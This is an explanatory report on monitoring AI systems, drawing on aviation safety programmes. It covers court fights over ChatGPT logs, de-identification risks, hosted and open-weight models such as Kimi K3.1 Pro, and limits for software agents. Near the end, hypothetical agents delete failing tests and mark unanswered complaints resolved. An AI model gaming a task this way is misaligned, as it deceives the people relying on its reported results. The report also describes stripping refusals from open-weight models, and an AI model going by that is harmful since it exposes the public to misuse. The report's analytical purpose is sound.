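In December 1995, an American Airlines flight crashed near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The families' lawyers asked for 23 ASAP documents, and American refused to hand them over. Judge Marcus (1997), in *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995*, sided with the airline for the time being. He used a test from *Jaffee v. Redmond*, the 1996 case in which the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy. A court considers four things:

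- whether disclosure would stop people from speaking frankly
- what the public gains from their frankness
- how much evidence the court would gain by refusing the privilege
- whether the states already recognise it.

Marcus accepted that pilots might stop reporting if opponents could use their reports in court. The court would then gain little by refusing the privilege, because pilots would no longer write the reports. But he made the privilege qualified, so the families could still overcome it by showing a specific need for the documents and no other way to get the information. He acknowledged that older reports could be vital to the families' case, because they might show that American already knew of hazards around Cali.

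After a Comair crash at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, another federal court reached the opposite conclusion. According to Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), the court read the 1996 statute as a limit on release to the general public, which did not bar giving reports to the families' lawyers under a confidentiality order. FAA regulations also allowed disclosure by court order. When Comair warned that the programme would "wither and die", the court replied that Comair should take that argument to the FAA or Congress.

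*Neill v. Colgan Air, Inc. et al* arose from a crash near Buffalo that killed 50 people. Judge Skretny (2013) followed the Lexington ruling and ordered Colgan to produce its ASAP reports from 2005 onwards. He noted that federal courts had not followed the Cali decision. He also found it significant that Congress had specifically protected cockpit voice recordings in lawsuits but not these reports.

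Recorded flight data would probably have a weaker claim to privilege than a pilot's report, because the risk of a lawsuit can lead a pilot to leave out an embarrassing detail but doesn't change what an airspeed sensor records. The airline could still respond to that risk by analysing less of the data.

### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and other publishers have brought similar cases. These copyright cases involve the same conversation logs that OpenAI would use for safety monitoring.

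In 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs, including chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* (Belanger, 2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein immediately rejected OpenAI's objection. That autumn, Wang ended OpenAI's duty to keep new chats. The order was roughly the reverse of airline practice, which is to remove identifying details from each flight's record within days.

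The publishers also wanted to search the logs. OpenAI stores them in compressed form, so even finding every mention of the Times would have meant decompressing billions of conversations. The two sides negotiated over a sample instead. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million. The law firm Anderson Kill says the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted chats, temporary chats and business accounts.

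In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample after de-identifying it, which means removing details that link a conversation to a person. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their requests:

- 20,000,000 × 0.001% = 200 conversations
- 20,000,000 × 0.006% = 1,200 conversations

On that estimate, at least 19,998,800 conversations would be irrelevant. OpenAI offered to use search terms to find the relevant ones and hand over only those. It cited a lawsuit over the weight-loss app Noom, in which the judge required such a search before the company handed over users' chats.

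Search terms would have protected far more people, but they would have made it harder to draw statistical conclusions about all of ChatGPT's conversations, which was why the parties had agreed to use a sample. A search would give the publishers a count and a denominator, but the count would include only what the search terms caught. If ChatGPT had closely paraphrased an article without naming the newspaper, the search could miss it. The search could also leave out conversations that contain no news, and those might help OpenAI argue that its use of the articles was fair.

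Wang refused to reconsider. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that she questioned why OpenAI had paid to de-identify all 20 million conversations if it never meant to produce them. OpenAI then updated its objection to cover another order, which gave the same logs to other plaintiffs in a class action (OpenAI, 2025).

Stein upheld both orders on 5 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). He found that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). OpenAI had relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court refused to give a regulator thousands of wiretapped calls without first limiting them to relevant ones. Stein did not apply that case because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily submitted their messages to OpenAI (National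 Law Review, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). He also ruled that Wang did not have to explain explicitly why she had rejected the search terms, Ars Technica reports.

Two months later, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

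The users had no lawyer of their own. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, an article critical of Wang's order, notes that users had no opportunity to defend their information, while the publishers could shield their own logs. OpenAI argued for its users' privacy, but it also had its own reasons to give the publishers as little as possible. At an airline, by contrast, the gatekeeper from the pilots' association represents the pilots whose flights are recorded.

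### The Tumbler Ridge chats

The publishers' lawyers must keep the 20 million conversations confidential. The public will be able to read most of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations, and everyone knows who wrote them. Survivors, witnesses and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI, whose staff had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 without telling the police. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs sealed. She ruled that OpenAI and Sam Altman had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed public access. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives her answers to their arguments:

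| OpenAI's argument | Judge Corley's answer |
|---|---|
| The court should seal all the logs | A blanket seal is "particularly inappropriate" because media coverage has already revealed many of the conversations |
| Canadian police are still investigating | The police have not asked for a seal |
| British Columbia's privacy law applies | The reference is vague, nobody from the province has claimed a privacy interest in more than a month, and its government opposes sealing |
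| The US Stored Communications Act prohibits disclosure | OpenAI has not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT |

Corley set the release for 8 December. She allowed narrow redactions of material such as tactical advice and instructions for making weapons or explosives, but refused the plaintiffs' request to also redact possible sexual content involving a minor. The attacker had told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health problems, and ChatGPT's response to her is a central issue in the case.

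Corley's ruling on the Stored Communications Act could matter beyond this case. If the Act does not cover chatbots, users lack a protection they may have assumed they had, and a company would not need the Act's emergency exception to warn the police. But Corley decided only that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applied, so another court could still apply it to a chatbot.

Users can't count on privilege either. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a fraud defendant could not withhold documents he had created with Claude while preparing his defence. The judge's reasons were that Claude is not a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose conversations, and that the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. The same questions might have been privileged if the defendant had put them to his lawyers.

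In another lawsuit, from September 2026, two ChatGPT users object to the monitoring itself. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has tested the claim. Checking whether a chatbot event is genuine can mean reading a stranger's messages. OpenAI also faces plaintiffs who object that its staff read a dangerous user's chats and did too little.

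### Why conversations are hard to de-identify

An airline can de-identify a flight record by deleting a few known fields, and the remaining data still show that the aircraft came in 28 knots too fast. Someone might identify the flight by matching a detailed flight path with public tracking records, but that wouldn't reveal who was flying it.

A conversation has no fixed field for identity. Suppose a user mentions that she is a teacher, has twins and takes medicine for an uncommon illness. Assume that these facts apply to 1 in 50, 1 in 60 and 1 in 200 adults, and that they are independent of each other. In a town of 50,000 adults, the expected number of people who match all three by chance is

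50,000 × 1/50 × 1/60 × 1/200 ≈ 0.08

So if one such person lives there, she is probably the only one. If software removes the town's name but the text still shows that she lives in a country of 40 million adults, about 67 people will match. That is a real improvement, but one more detail could narrow the group again. The details that identify a user are often the ones a safety analyst needs. If the software also deleted the job, the twins and the illness, a reviewer couldn't tell whether ChatGPT gave her safe advice about the medicine.

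OpenAI's objection cites a well-known failure of anonymization. In 2006 the internet company AOL released searches by 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much a language model could infer from ChatGPT logs. They paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their full histories, about 1.24 million messages in total, and to state their age, gender and country. A model labelled 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information. That share may be too high, because the researchers told the model to assume that users' questions were about themselves.

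For the main test, the researchers used the model Llama-3.3-70B to remove messages in which users stated their own demographic details, such as "as a 25 year old woman". They then asked the same model to infer the details of 1,057 users from what remained. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (how many of the model's answers for a group are right) and recall (how many members of the group it finds):

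F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For Pakistan, precision was 0.98 and recall 0.53, so F1 was about 0.69. When the model answered "Pakistan", it was nearly always right, but it missed almost half of the Pakistani users. The table gives the average for each attribute, weighted by group size.

| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
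| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

When the model identified a user's country or gender correctly, it had typically settled on the answer within the first 5% of the user's history. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked technical questions, and it placed many Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Someone who relied on such guesses to trace a user could therefore accuse the wrong person.

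The results don't show that anyone could name the people in the 20 million logs. Knowing that a user is a woman in Brazil leaves tens of millions of candidates. The country score may also overstate how much information remains after careful redaction. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed named entities such as places, but in their methods section they write that the software only flagged them. If the place names stayed in, a question about renewing a driving licence in Lagos would have revealed the country.

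The volunteers also donated complete histories, averaging more than 1,000 messages each, so 5% of an average history is roughly 60 messages. The publishers' sample contains individual conversations, most of them probably much shorter. But a colleague or other attacker who already knows something about a person needs far less text than a model that starts with no information. The tests of Clio's cluster descriptions showed that summaries don't remove the risk either.

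### Does the threat of lawsuits discourage monitoring?

If a court can order a company to produce its records, the company has a reason to delete them soon or avoid examining them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of reviewing flagged accounts prevents 4 serious injuries that would each have led to a $10 million settlement. In 10 other cases, staff read an account and wrongly did nothing, and the record of their review adds $5 million to each settlement. The reviews would then cost the company $10 million more in settlements than they saved.

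- Saved by reviewing: 4 × $10 million = $40 million
- Added by the records: 10 × $5 million = $50 million

The reviews prevented four injuries, but the company would be $10 million better off if it had never done them. A privilege for the reviews would remove the $50 million. The law could also fix the incentive by making it just as expensive not to do the reviews, and the victims would then keep their evidence.

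Aviation offers a partial test of how strong this incentive is. After the Lexington ruling, Prater, speaking for pilots, said it had "the potential of destroying the program nationwide", according to Claims Journal's *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting* (2008). The judge compared Comair's similar warnings to cymbals banging together. The worst of these warnings did not come true. ASAP still existed when Skretny ruled against Colgan five years later, and the number of US operators with flight data monitoring programmes grew from 12 in 2001 to 57 in 2026. But this growth doesn't show that pilots' reports stayed as candid as before. Airlines also kept their protection from FAA enforcement throughout, which may have mattered more to them than the risk of a lawsuit after a rare crash.

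AI companies have less protection for their safety records than airlines do, and they face lawsuits more often. The Raine family's complaint, for example, cites the number of messages that OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged as evidence against the company. A company without a classifier would have had no such number, so companies have an incentive to collect and keep fewer safety records. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is responding to this incentive, because a short retention period also protects users who want their chats deleted.

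Victims have a strong case for access too. Rapoport and Teich argue in *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* (2023) that the public should know about wrongful conduct and its legal consequences. They represent the families of crash victims, so they benefit from broad access to evidence, but the argument does not depend on that. The Tumbler Ridge attacker is dead, and OpenAI may hold the only complete record of what ChatGPT told her. Without it, a jury would have to rely on leaks and the company's own account. The Cruise case showed how misleading a company's account can be, and how useful a recording is for checking it.

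A confidentiality order can reduce the conflict. In the Cali case, Marcus doubted that such an order would reassure pilots, because opponents would still use their reports in court even with the names removed. A ChatGPT user whose conversation is in the publishers' sample has less to fear, because the lawsuit is between other people. The danger is that someone recognises the conversation, and a strict order reduces this risk by limiting how many people can read it.

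### An AI privilege or a protected safety channel

Altman has called for an "AI privilege", which would treat some conversations with a chatbot like those with a doctor or lawyer. *Jaffee*'s test helps to assess the idea. People do tell ChatGPT things they would tell a therapist, and the public benefits if they can safely ask for help. OpenAI's objection cites a warning in an opinion piece that disclosure "will destroy the candid relationship" that makes AI useful.

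There is little evidence for that warning. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by about 80% between April 2025 and February 2026, while the publishers were demanding the logs. Some users may have become more guarded, which those totals would not show. But if most people keep writing frankly without a privilege, granting one would deprive courts of evidence without making users much franker. In this respect, chatbot conversations seem to differ from the pilots' reports in the Cali case, which Marcus thought might disappear.

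A therapist also owes duties to the patient, and in many US states must act on a serious threat to an identifiable person. A chatbot company generally has neither duty. If Congress created an AI privilege without adding them, users' conversations would be protected like those with a therapist, but the company would not have to take on a therapist's responsibilities.

A protected safety channel would follow the FAA's rules instead. A company would send a regulator its event definitions, counts and corrective actions, and the regulator would promise not to publish them or use them to punish the company, except for criminal or deliberate acts. As in aviation, the regulator could withdraw the protection from a company that ignored an adverse trend. A stronger version would add a qualified privilege like the one in the Cali ruling, so that people suing the company could obtain its internal safety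 reviews only if they showed a specific need.

The proposals would affect the two ChatGPT cases differently:

| Proposal | Mainly protects | The publishers' 20 million logs | The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI privilege held by the user | Users | Users could object to disclosure, or the publishers would need an exception | The attacker's estate might be able to withhold the chats from the victims |
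| Safety channel without a privilege | The company, from the regulator | No effect | No effect on the chats or on internal reviews held by OpenAI |
| Qualified privilege for safety reviews | The company and its reviewers | No effect on the chats | Victims would get the chats but need a special reason to see the reviews |

The effect of an AI privilege would depend on who held it. If it belonged to users, the Raines could presumably waive it for their son and use his conversations against OpenAI. If OpenAI could also invoke it, the company could withhold ChatGPT's replies from the family of the person who received them.

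Aviation's rules protect both pilots and airlines, because both provide safety information and either may have made the mistake. With a chatbot, the user provides the conversation, but the mistake may be in the company's model or in its decision about what to do next. A reporting channel that only shields the company from punishment would not protect the user whose messages it contains. It would also need limits on who can read conversations, how long the company keeps them and when it can pass them to the police.

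Courts could separate the conversation from the company's assessment of it. Marcus noted that where courts have recognised a privilege for self-critical analysis, it usually covers opinions in a report rather than objective facts. Under such a rule, victims would get what the user and the chatbot wrote, while reviewers could discuss their mistakes more openly. Classifier scores would be the hardest to categorise. A score of 0.93 for self-harm resembles an opinion because it is the company's automated judgement of a message. But it is also evidence of what the company's system detected and when, which may be the fact the family most needs to prove in a negligence case.

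## Kimi K3.1 Pro and hosted models: who can monitor a model run by others

In the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI had the conversations because they took place in its own app. Many people use a model through another company's product, or run a copy of it themselves. The company that trained the model may then have no conversations to analyse, protect or hand over to a court.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is available in several of these ways. Moonshot launched it in its own apps and programming interface in October 2026, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. On 4 November it also published the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how the model responds. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that they are on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, so other organisations can run the model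 independently.

### Four ways to run a model

In a provider's own app, one company runs everything. A programming interface, or API, lets another company, the deployer, build the model into its own product by having its software send text to the model and receive replies. A cloud reseller such as Amazon runs models from several developers on its own servers and sells access to deployers. An operator that has downloaded a model's weights can run it without anything more from the developer.

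| | Provider's own app | Provider's API | Cloud reseller | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the conversation? | Provider | Deployer, and provider for as long as its terms allow | Deployer and reseller, usually not the provider | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who knows the user's identity? | Provider, from the account | Deployer | Deployer | Whoever runs the copy, if anyone |
| Who sees the surrounding product? | Provider | Deployer | Deployer | Whoever runs the copy |
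| Who learns the outcome? | Usually nobody | Sometimes the deployer | Sometimes the deployer | Sometimes whoever runs the copy |
| Who can change or withdraw the model? | Provider | Provider | Provider and reseller, under their contract | Each operator, for its own copy only |

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on a provider's API, and a customer asks how much of a medicine is safe. The provider receives the question but may not know whether a pharmacist or a worried parent is asking. It also can't see that the chain's app cuts off long replies, which hides the warning at the end. The chain knows both and may hear from the customer if something goes wrong. It can fix the app, rewrite the chatbot's instructions or switch to another model, but only the provider can retrain the current one.

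An airline holds its flight data and can act on it. With a hosted model, the deployer is better placed to learn about harm, but the provider can more easily correct the cause in every product at once.

### Zero data retention and cloud terms

A provider may process a conversation without keeping it. Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider uses the text to produce a reply and then stores neither. Hospitals and law firms want such agreements because they handle other people's private information, and the court orders for ChatGPT logs showed why a promise of confidentiality may not be enough. OpenAI said that the 2025 order to preserve its logs did not affect API customers with zero data retention.

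Providers revise these terms often. In 2025, those of three large services were as follows:

| Service | Standard terms | With zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Kept prompts and replies for up to 30 days to check for abuse | Stored neither, for customers it had approved |
| Anthropic's API | Deleted prompts and replies within 30 days, but could keep flagged ones for up to two years | Still kept the results of its safety classifiers |
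| Amazon Bedrock, a cloud reseller | Stored no prompts or replies and gave model developers no access to them | Already the standard |

A provider can still run a classifier while the text passes through and block a dangerous reply. It can also record a rate, such as 12 flags in 10,000 requests, without keeping the requests. But nobody can later check whether the 12 flags were correct, and if the provider changes its threshold for flagging, it can't apply the new one to last month's text. An airline also deletes some details soon after a flight, but it keeps data such as airspeed, so it can recheck old events and apply new thresholds to past flights.

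Companies also build on one another's services. A school might buy a homework helper from a software firm, which rents a chatbot from a second firm, which uses a model from a cloud reseller. A teacher who notices a harmful answer would complain to the software firm, which may not know which model wrote it. If the model is open-weight, the company hosting it can vary too. Willison (2026) found seven companies offering Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different hosts, so two messages from one user could end up in two companies' logs.

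### A harm that no deployer can see

Suppose 40 deployers build health chatbots on the same model, and each has 1,000 conversations a month about doses of children's medicine. An update raises the rate of dangerously wrong doses from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 4 in 10,000. A single deployer can then expect 0.1 cases a month before the update and 0.4 after it. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, gives the likely spread:

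| Wrong doses in one month | Deployers before the update | Deployers after the update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 27 |
| One | 4 | 11 |
| Two | 0 | 2 |
| Three or more | 0 | 0 |

Most deployers see nothing in either month. The others see one or two cases, which they could easily put down to chance. If each deployer investigates only after three cases in a month, there is a 73% chance that none will investigate, even on the generous assumption that they recognise every wrong dose.

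Across all 40 deployers, the count rises from 4 to 16. If the average is 4, a count of 16 or more would occur by chance in only about 1 month in 200,000, so anyone who could see the total, such as a provider with access to all the conversations, would know that something had changed. If the provider could read conversations from only 10 deployers, because the rest had zero retention or used a reseller, its count would rise from 1 to 4. That happens by chance in about 1 month in 50, so it would be a reason to look further but not much more.

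Misuse can be spread out in the same way. Anthropic was able to find a spam network using Clio because the accounts were all on its own service and their requests formed one large cluster. If the spammers had split their requests among seven hosts of an open-weight model, each host might have seen only a few harmless requests for keywords.

Aviation has a remedy for both problems. Many US airlines share de-identified data through ASIAS, a joint programme with the FAA, so analysts can find patterns too rare for one airline to notice. Every aircraft has a known manufacturer and a registration, and when the cause of a problem is in the aircraft, the FAA can order all US operators of that type to make a repair. Modifying an airliner also requires approval. Nobody keeps a register of copies of a downloaded model, and an operator can alter its copy without telling anyone.

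### What Moonshot did before releasing the weights

When Kimi K3.1 Pro runs on someone else's computers, Moonshot receives no record of the conversations. A developer could ship software that reports back, but the operator could delete it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that developers of open-weight models are less able to restrict access or update safeguards. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them. Moonshot therefore had to build any precaution it wanted in every copy before 4 November.

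Moonshot's main precaution was to remove security material from the model's training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data from an intermediate stage of training and in the tasks used later for reinforcement learning. It removed that material from both but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

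To measure the effect, Moonshot used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It passed if it could make the program run code of its choosing within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

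| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But that 9.5-point loss was only about a sixth of the 57.2 points the new model would otherwise have gained over K3.

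The removal might hinder an attacker even less if they make more attempts. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, six attempts instead of three would leave 0.095² ≈ 0.9% of tasks unsolved without the removal and 0.19² ≈ 3.6% with it. The gap would shrink from 9.5 points to 2.7. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would probably help less than this, but the removal still seems more likely to delay an attacker than to stop one.

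Moonshot said that it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier" of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), supports this. The two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, and neither completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

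Moonshot met its own standard and still released a freely available model that was far better at hacking than K3. The standard is relative to what others have already released, so it permits more dangerous open models as the closed ones improve. It also doesn't cover flattery, delusions or bad medical advice, which a developer can't remove by leaving out a category of data.

### Testing before release

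Outsiders could test K3 before its release became irreversible. Moonshot launched K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, published a joint evaluation, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found K3 significantly weaker at cyberattacks than the newest leading models. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

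If the result had been alarming, Moonshot could have delayed releasing the weights and kept the model on its own servers. A two-step launch therefore gives a developer something like a monitored trial period. For K3.1 Pro, the gap was 12 days, when Moonshot could have looked for problems in its own users' conversations, although 12 days is short for finding rare ones.

The K3 result was also soon out of date. K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training, scored more than twice as high on Moonshot's hacking test three months later. Others can also train a downloaded model further, though few have Moonshot's computing power. A clean result for one version is therefore little evidence about later versions built from it. Even for the version tested, the result shows what the model can do in a laboratory, not what people will use it for, much as an aircraft's certification doesn't show how crews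 will fly it.

Providers of closed models can give some advance warning about open ones, but only if they share the misuse they find. In July, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, reaches a similar figure based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. If a provider reports a new kind of misuse from its own logs in June, defenders can expect people to be able to do the same with unmonitored copies of open models by about the end of the year.

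### Hosts, downloads and reports from deployers

Few people can run Kimi K3.1 Pro at home. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese technology site IT Home). An Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so storing the parameters alone would take ten of them. Most users will therefore rent the model from a host.

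Hosts could do much of what a provider does with its own service, such as scanning requests, banning accounts and counting events. There is also demand for outside hosts. Moonshot stopped accepting new K3 subscribers three days after unveiling the model because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

But customers can leave a strict host for a lenient one that runs the same model at the same price. Most of the seven hosts that Willison found charged exactly what Moonshot did. A host that advertises privacy may also have promised to keep no logs. The hardware needed for the largest models deters only casual users from running them themselves, and smaller models need much less hardware.

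The K3 licence gives Moonshot some leverage over large hosts. A company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million in 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot could use these agreements to require event counts and incident reports, which would give it part of the total that was missing in the example of the 40 deployers. The rule doesn't cover small hosts or companies that run the model only for themselves, and criminals will ignore it.

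Download counts can't fill this gap because they don't measure use. One company might download the weights once and serve ten million people, while a thousand downloads might come from automated software tests. Dividing harmful incidents by downloads would be like dividing fast approaches by the number of aircraft sold, when some aircraft never fly and others carry most of the world's passengers.

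Agent Arena, a public ranking of AI agents, comes closer to measuring use. It uses signals from real sessions, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands, to estimate how much each model improves or worsens results compared with the average. Over more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored +5.1%, up from +0.9% for K3. On a separate measure of reliability in running commands, the score rose from −4.5% to +7.9%.

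These rates have a known denominator and are collected by someone other than the developer, and a sudden fall would be worth investigating. But the sessions come from people who chose to use a public testing service, so they probably include few attackers or people in a mental health crisis. Praise and complaints are also the kind of signal that failed to reveal GPT-4o's flattery.

Reports from deployers could reveal more serious harm. If all the deployers in the medicine example had reported each wrong dose to one place, someone would have seen all 16. The reports would have to name the exact model version, which a company several links down the chain may not know. They would also have to include the number of conversations, so that an error rate could be calculated. Some laws require providers and deployers to report, but someone who has downloaded a model to commit a crime won't report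 the results.

### Modified copies

The people who least want monitoring can also change the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Andrew Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses. Anyone with the weights can disable that part. By July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). One uploader was advertising an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 within about a week of the weights' release.

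Hugging Face forbids models designed for cyberattacks. In October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for that purpose but left similar models up, and it did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated them differently. Removing a model makes it harder to find but does not affect copies people already have. Removal may still be worthwhile. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, points out that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the modified model to everyone.

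Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing safeguards, replies that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Such a model has lawful uses. A security team, for example, might need one because an ordinary model keeps refusing its requests. The number of modified models is therefore no better a measure of misuse than the number of downloads.

Researchers can at least test what a modified copy can do. In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions had been removed. A developer could run such tests on its own model before publishing the weights, and decide whether to release it based on the modified version rather than the original.

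Moonshot's approach has an advantage here because disabling refusals makes a model willing to help but doesn't teach it what Moonshot left out. An attacker would have to train that skill back in, which takes data, computing power and some expertise. Moonshot's own results suggest there was only a limited amount of skill to restore.

### What outsiders gain from open weights

Open weights also make a model easier for outsiders to examine. A university can repeat a test on the same version a year later, while a company can change a hosted model overnight. Researchers can also study the model's internal activity, as Mishra and colleagues did when they found that monitors flagged harmless requests containing violent words. Although Arditi's work gave people a way to disable refusals, it also showed how fragile those refusals were.

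Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, especially organisations with old software that nobody has checked for years. AISI lists several benefits of open models, including private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks, open collaboration and some kinds of safety research. Much of this would be impossible through a provider's app.

Outsiders who examine the model this way still don't see how people use it. The aviation equivalent would be letting every engineer in the world inspect an aircraft's design while nobody collected data from its flights. The inspection might find a fault that the manufacturer had missed or hidden, but it wouldn't show that crews at one airport had started to land too fast.

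Open weights, however, let some operators monitor a model more as an airline monitors its flights. A hospital could, for example, run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers to draft discharge letters. It would have every draft, the doctors' corrections and the patients' later records, and it would know how many letters the model had written. It could set a limit on the share of letters in which a doctor had to correct a dose, and the model would not change unless the hospital changed it. If that share rose, staff could alter the instructions or stop using the model the same afternoon. The hospital could do all this without sending patients' records to an AI company.

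If the hospital used a hosted model under a zero-retention agreement, it could still keep most of these records, but the provider might update or retire the model while the hospital was tracking a trend. The hospital's advantage comes from its one narrow task and a doctor who checks each result. A company that ran the same weights as a general chatbot would get an equally complete log but would still have to decide what counts as an event.

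## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in: permissions as limits for software agents

Events are easier to define for software agents than for chatbots, because agents act by running commands, changing files and sending requests over a network. A company can therefore write down in advance which files an agent may delete and how much money it may spend.

### An event set for an agent

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to maintain its website. The firm gives it one folder to work in, a list of approved servers and a monthly budget of x dollars. A short event set in the airline format might be:

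| Event | Trigger | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion outside the folder | Agent tries to delete a file that is not in its assigned folder | Record of file operations |
| Unlisted server | Agent sends a request to a server that is not on the approved list | Network records |
| Over the spending cap | Spent this month + next purchase > x | Payment records |

The third event is based on total spending because five $45 orders would exceed a $200 cap, although no single order looks large. Some events will be false alarms, as in aviation. For example, installing a program can delete temporary files elsewhere on the computer.

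These limits can also work as permissions. Airline software finds a fast approach days after the landing, but the software that runs an agent can block a command before it takes effect. A blocked attempt does no harm, and the firm can still count it as a useful precursor.

To turn the count into a rate, the firm has to choose between actions and tasks as the denominator. With invented numbers, the two can point in opposite directions:

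| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actions per task | 20 | 60 |
| Blocked attempts | 20 | 30 |
| Blocked attempts per 10,000 actions | 10 | 5 |
| Blocked attempts per 1,000 tasks | 20 | 30 |

The newer version looks twice as good per action only because it takes three times as many actions. The firm should probably care more about the rate per task, since it wants the work finished, however many actions that takes.

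### Permitted actions that defeat the purpose

An agent can stay within all three limits and still not do what the user wanted. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails 3 of its 50 tests. The agent deletes those three tests, so the program passes the remaining 47 without being repaired. The deleted files were in the assigned folder, and the agent contacted no server and spent nothing.

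In another case, a manager asks an agent to clear a backlog of 400 customer complaints. The agent marks all 400 as resolved without answering any of them. The complaints system is on the approved list, and the agent has permission to close complaints.

The firm could add an event for each trick it discovered, but an event for deleted tests would also flag ordinary work, because programmers often have good reasons to delete a test. An agent could satisfy a rule against closing unanswered complaints by sending every customer the same useless sentence. Someone has to compare the action with the request to recognise either failure, because the usual measures show success when the tests pass and the backlog is gone.

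### How often people step in

A person watching the agent might notice the deleted tests. Some of the best figures on how closely people watch come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studied the company's programming agent Claude Code and the agents that customers build on its API.

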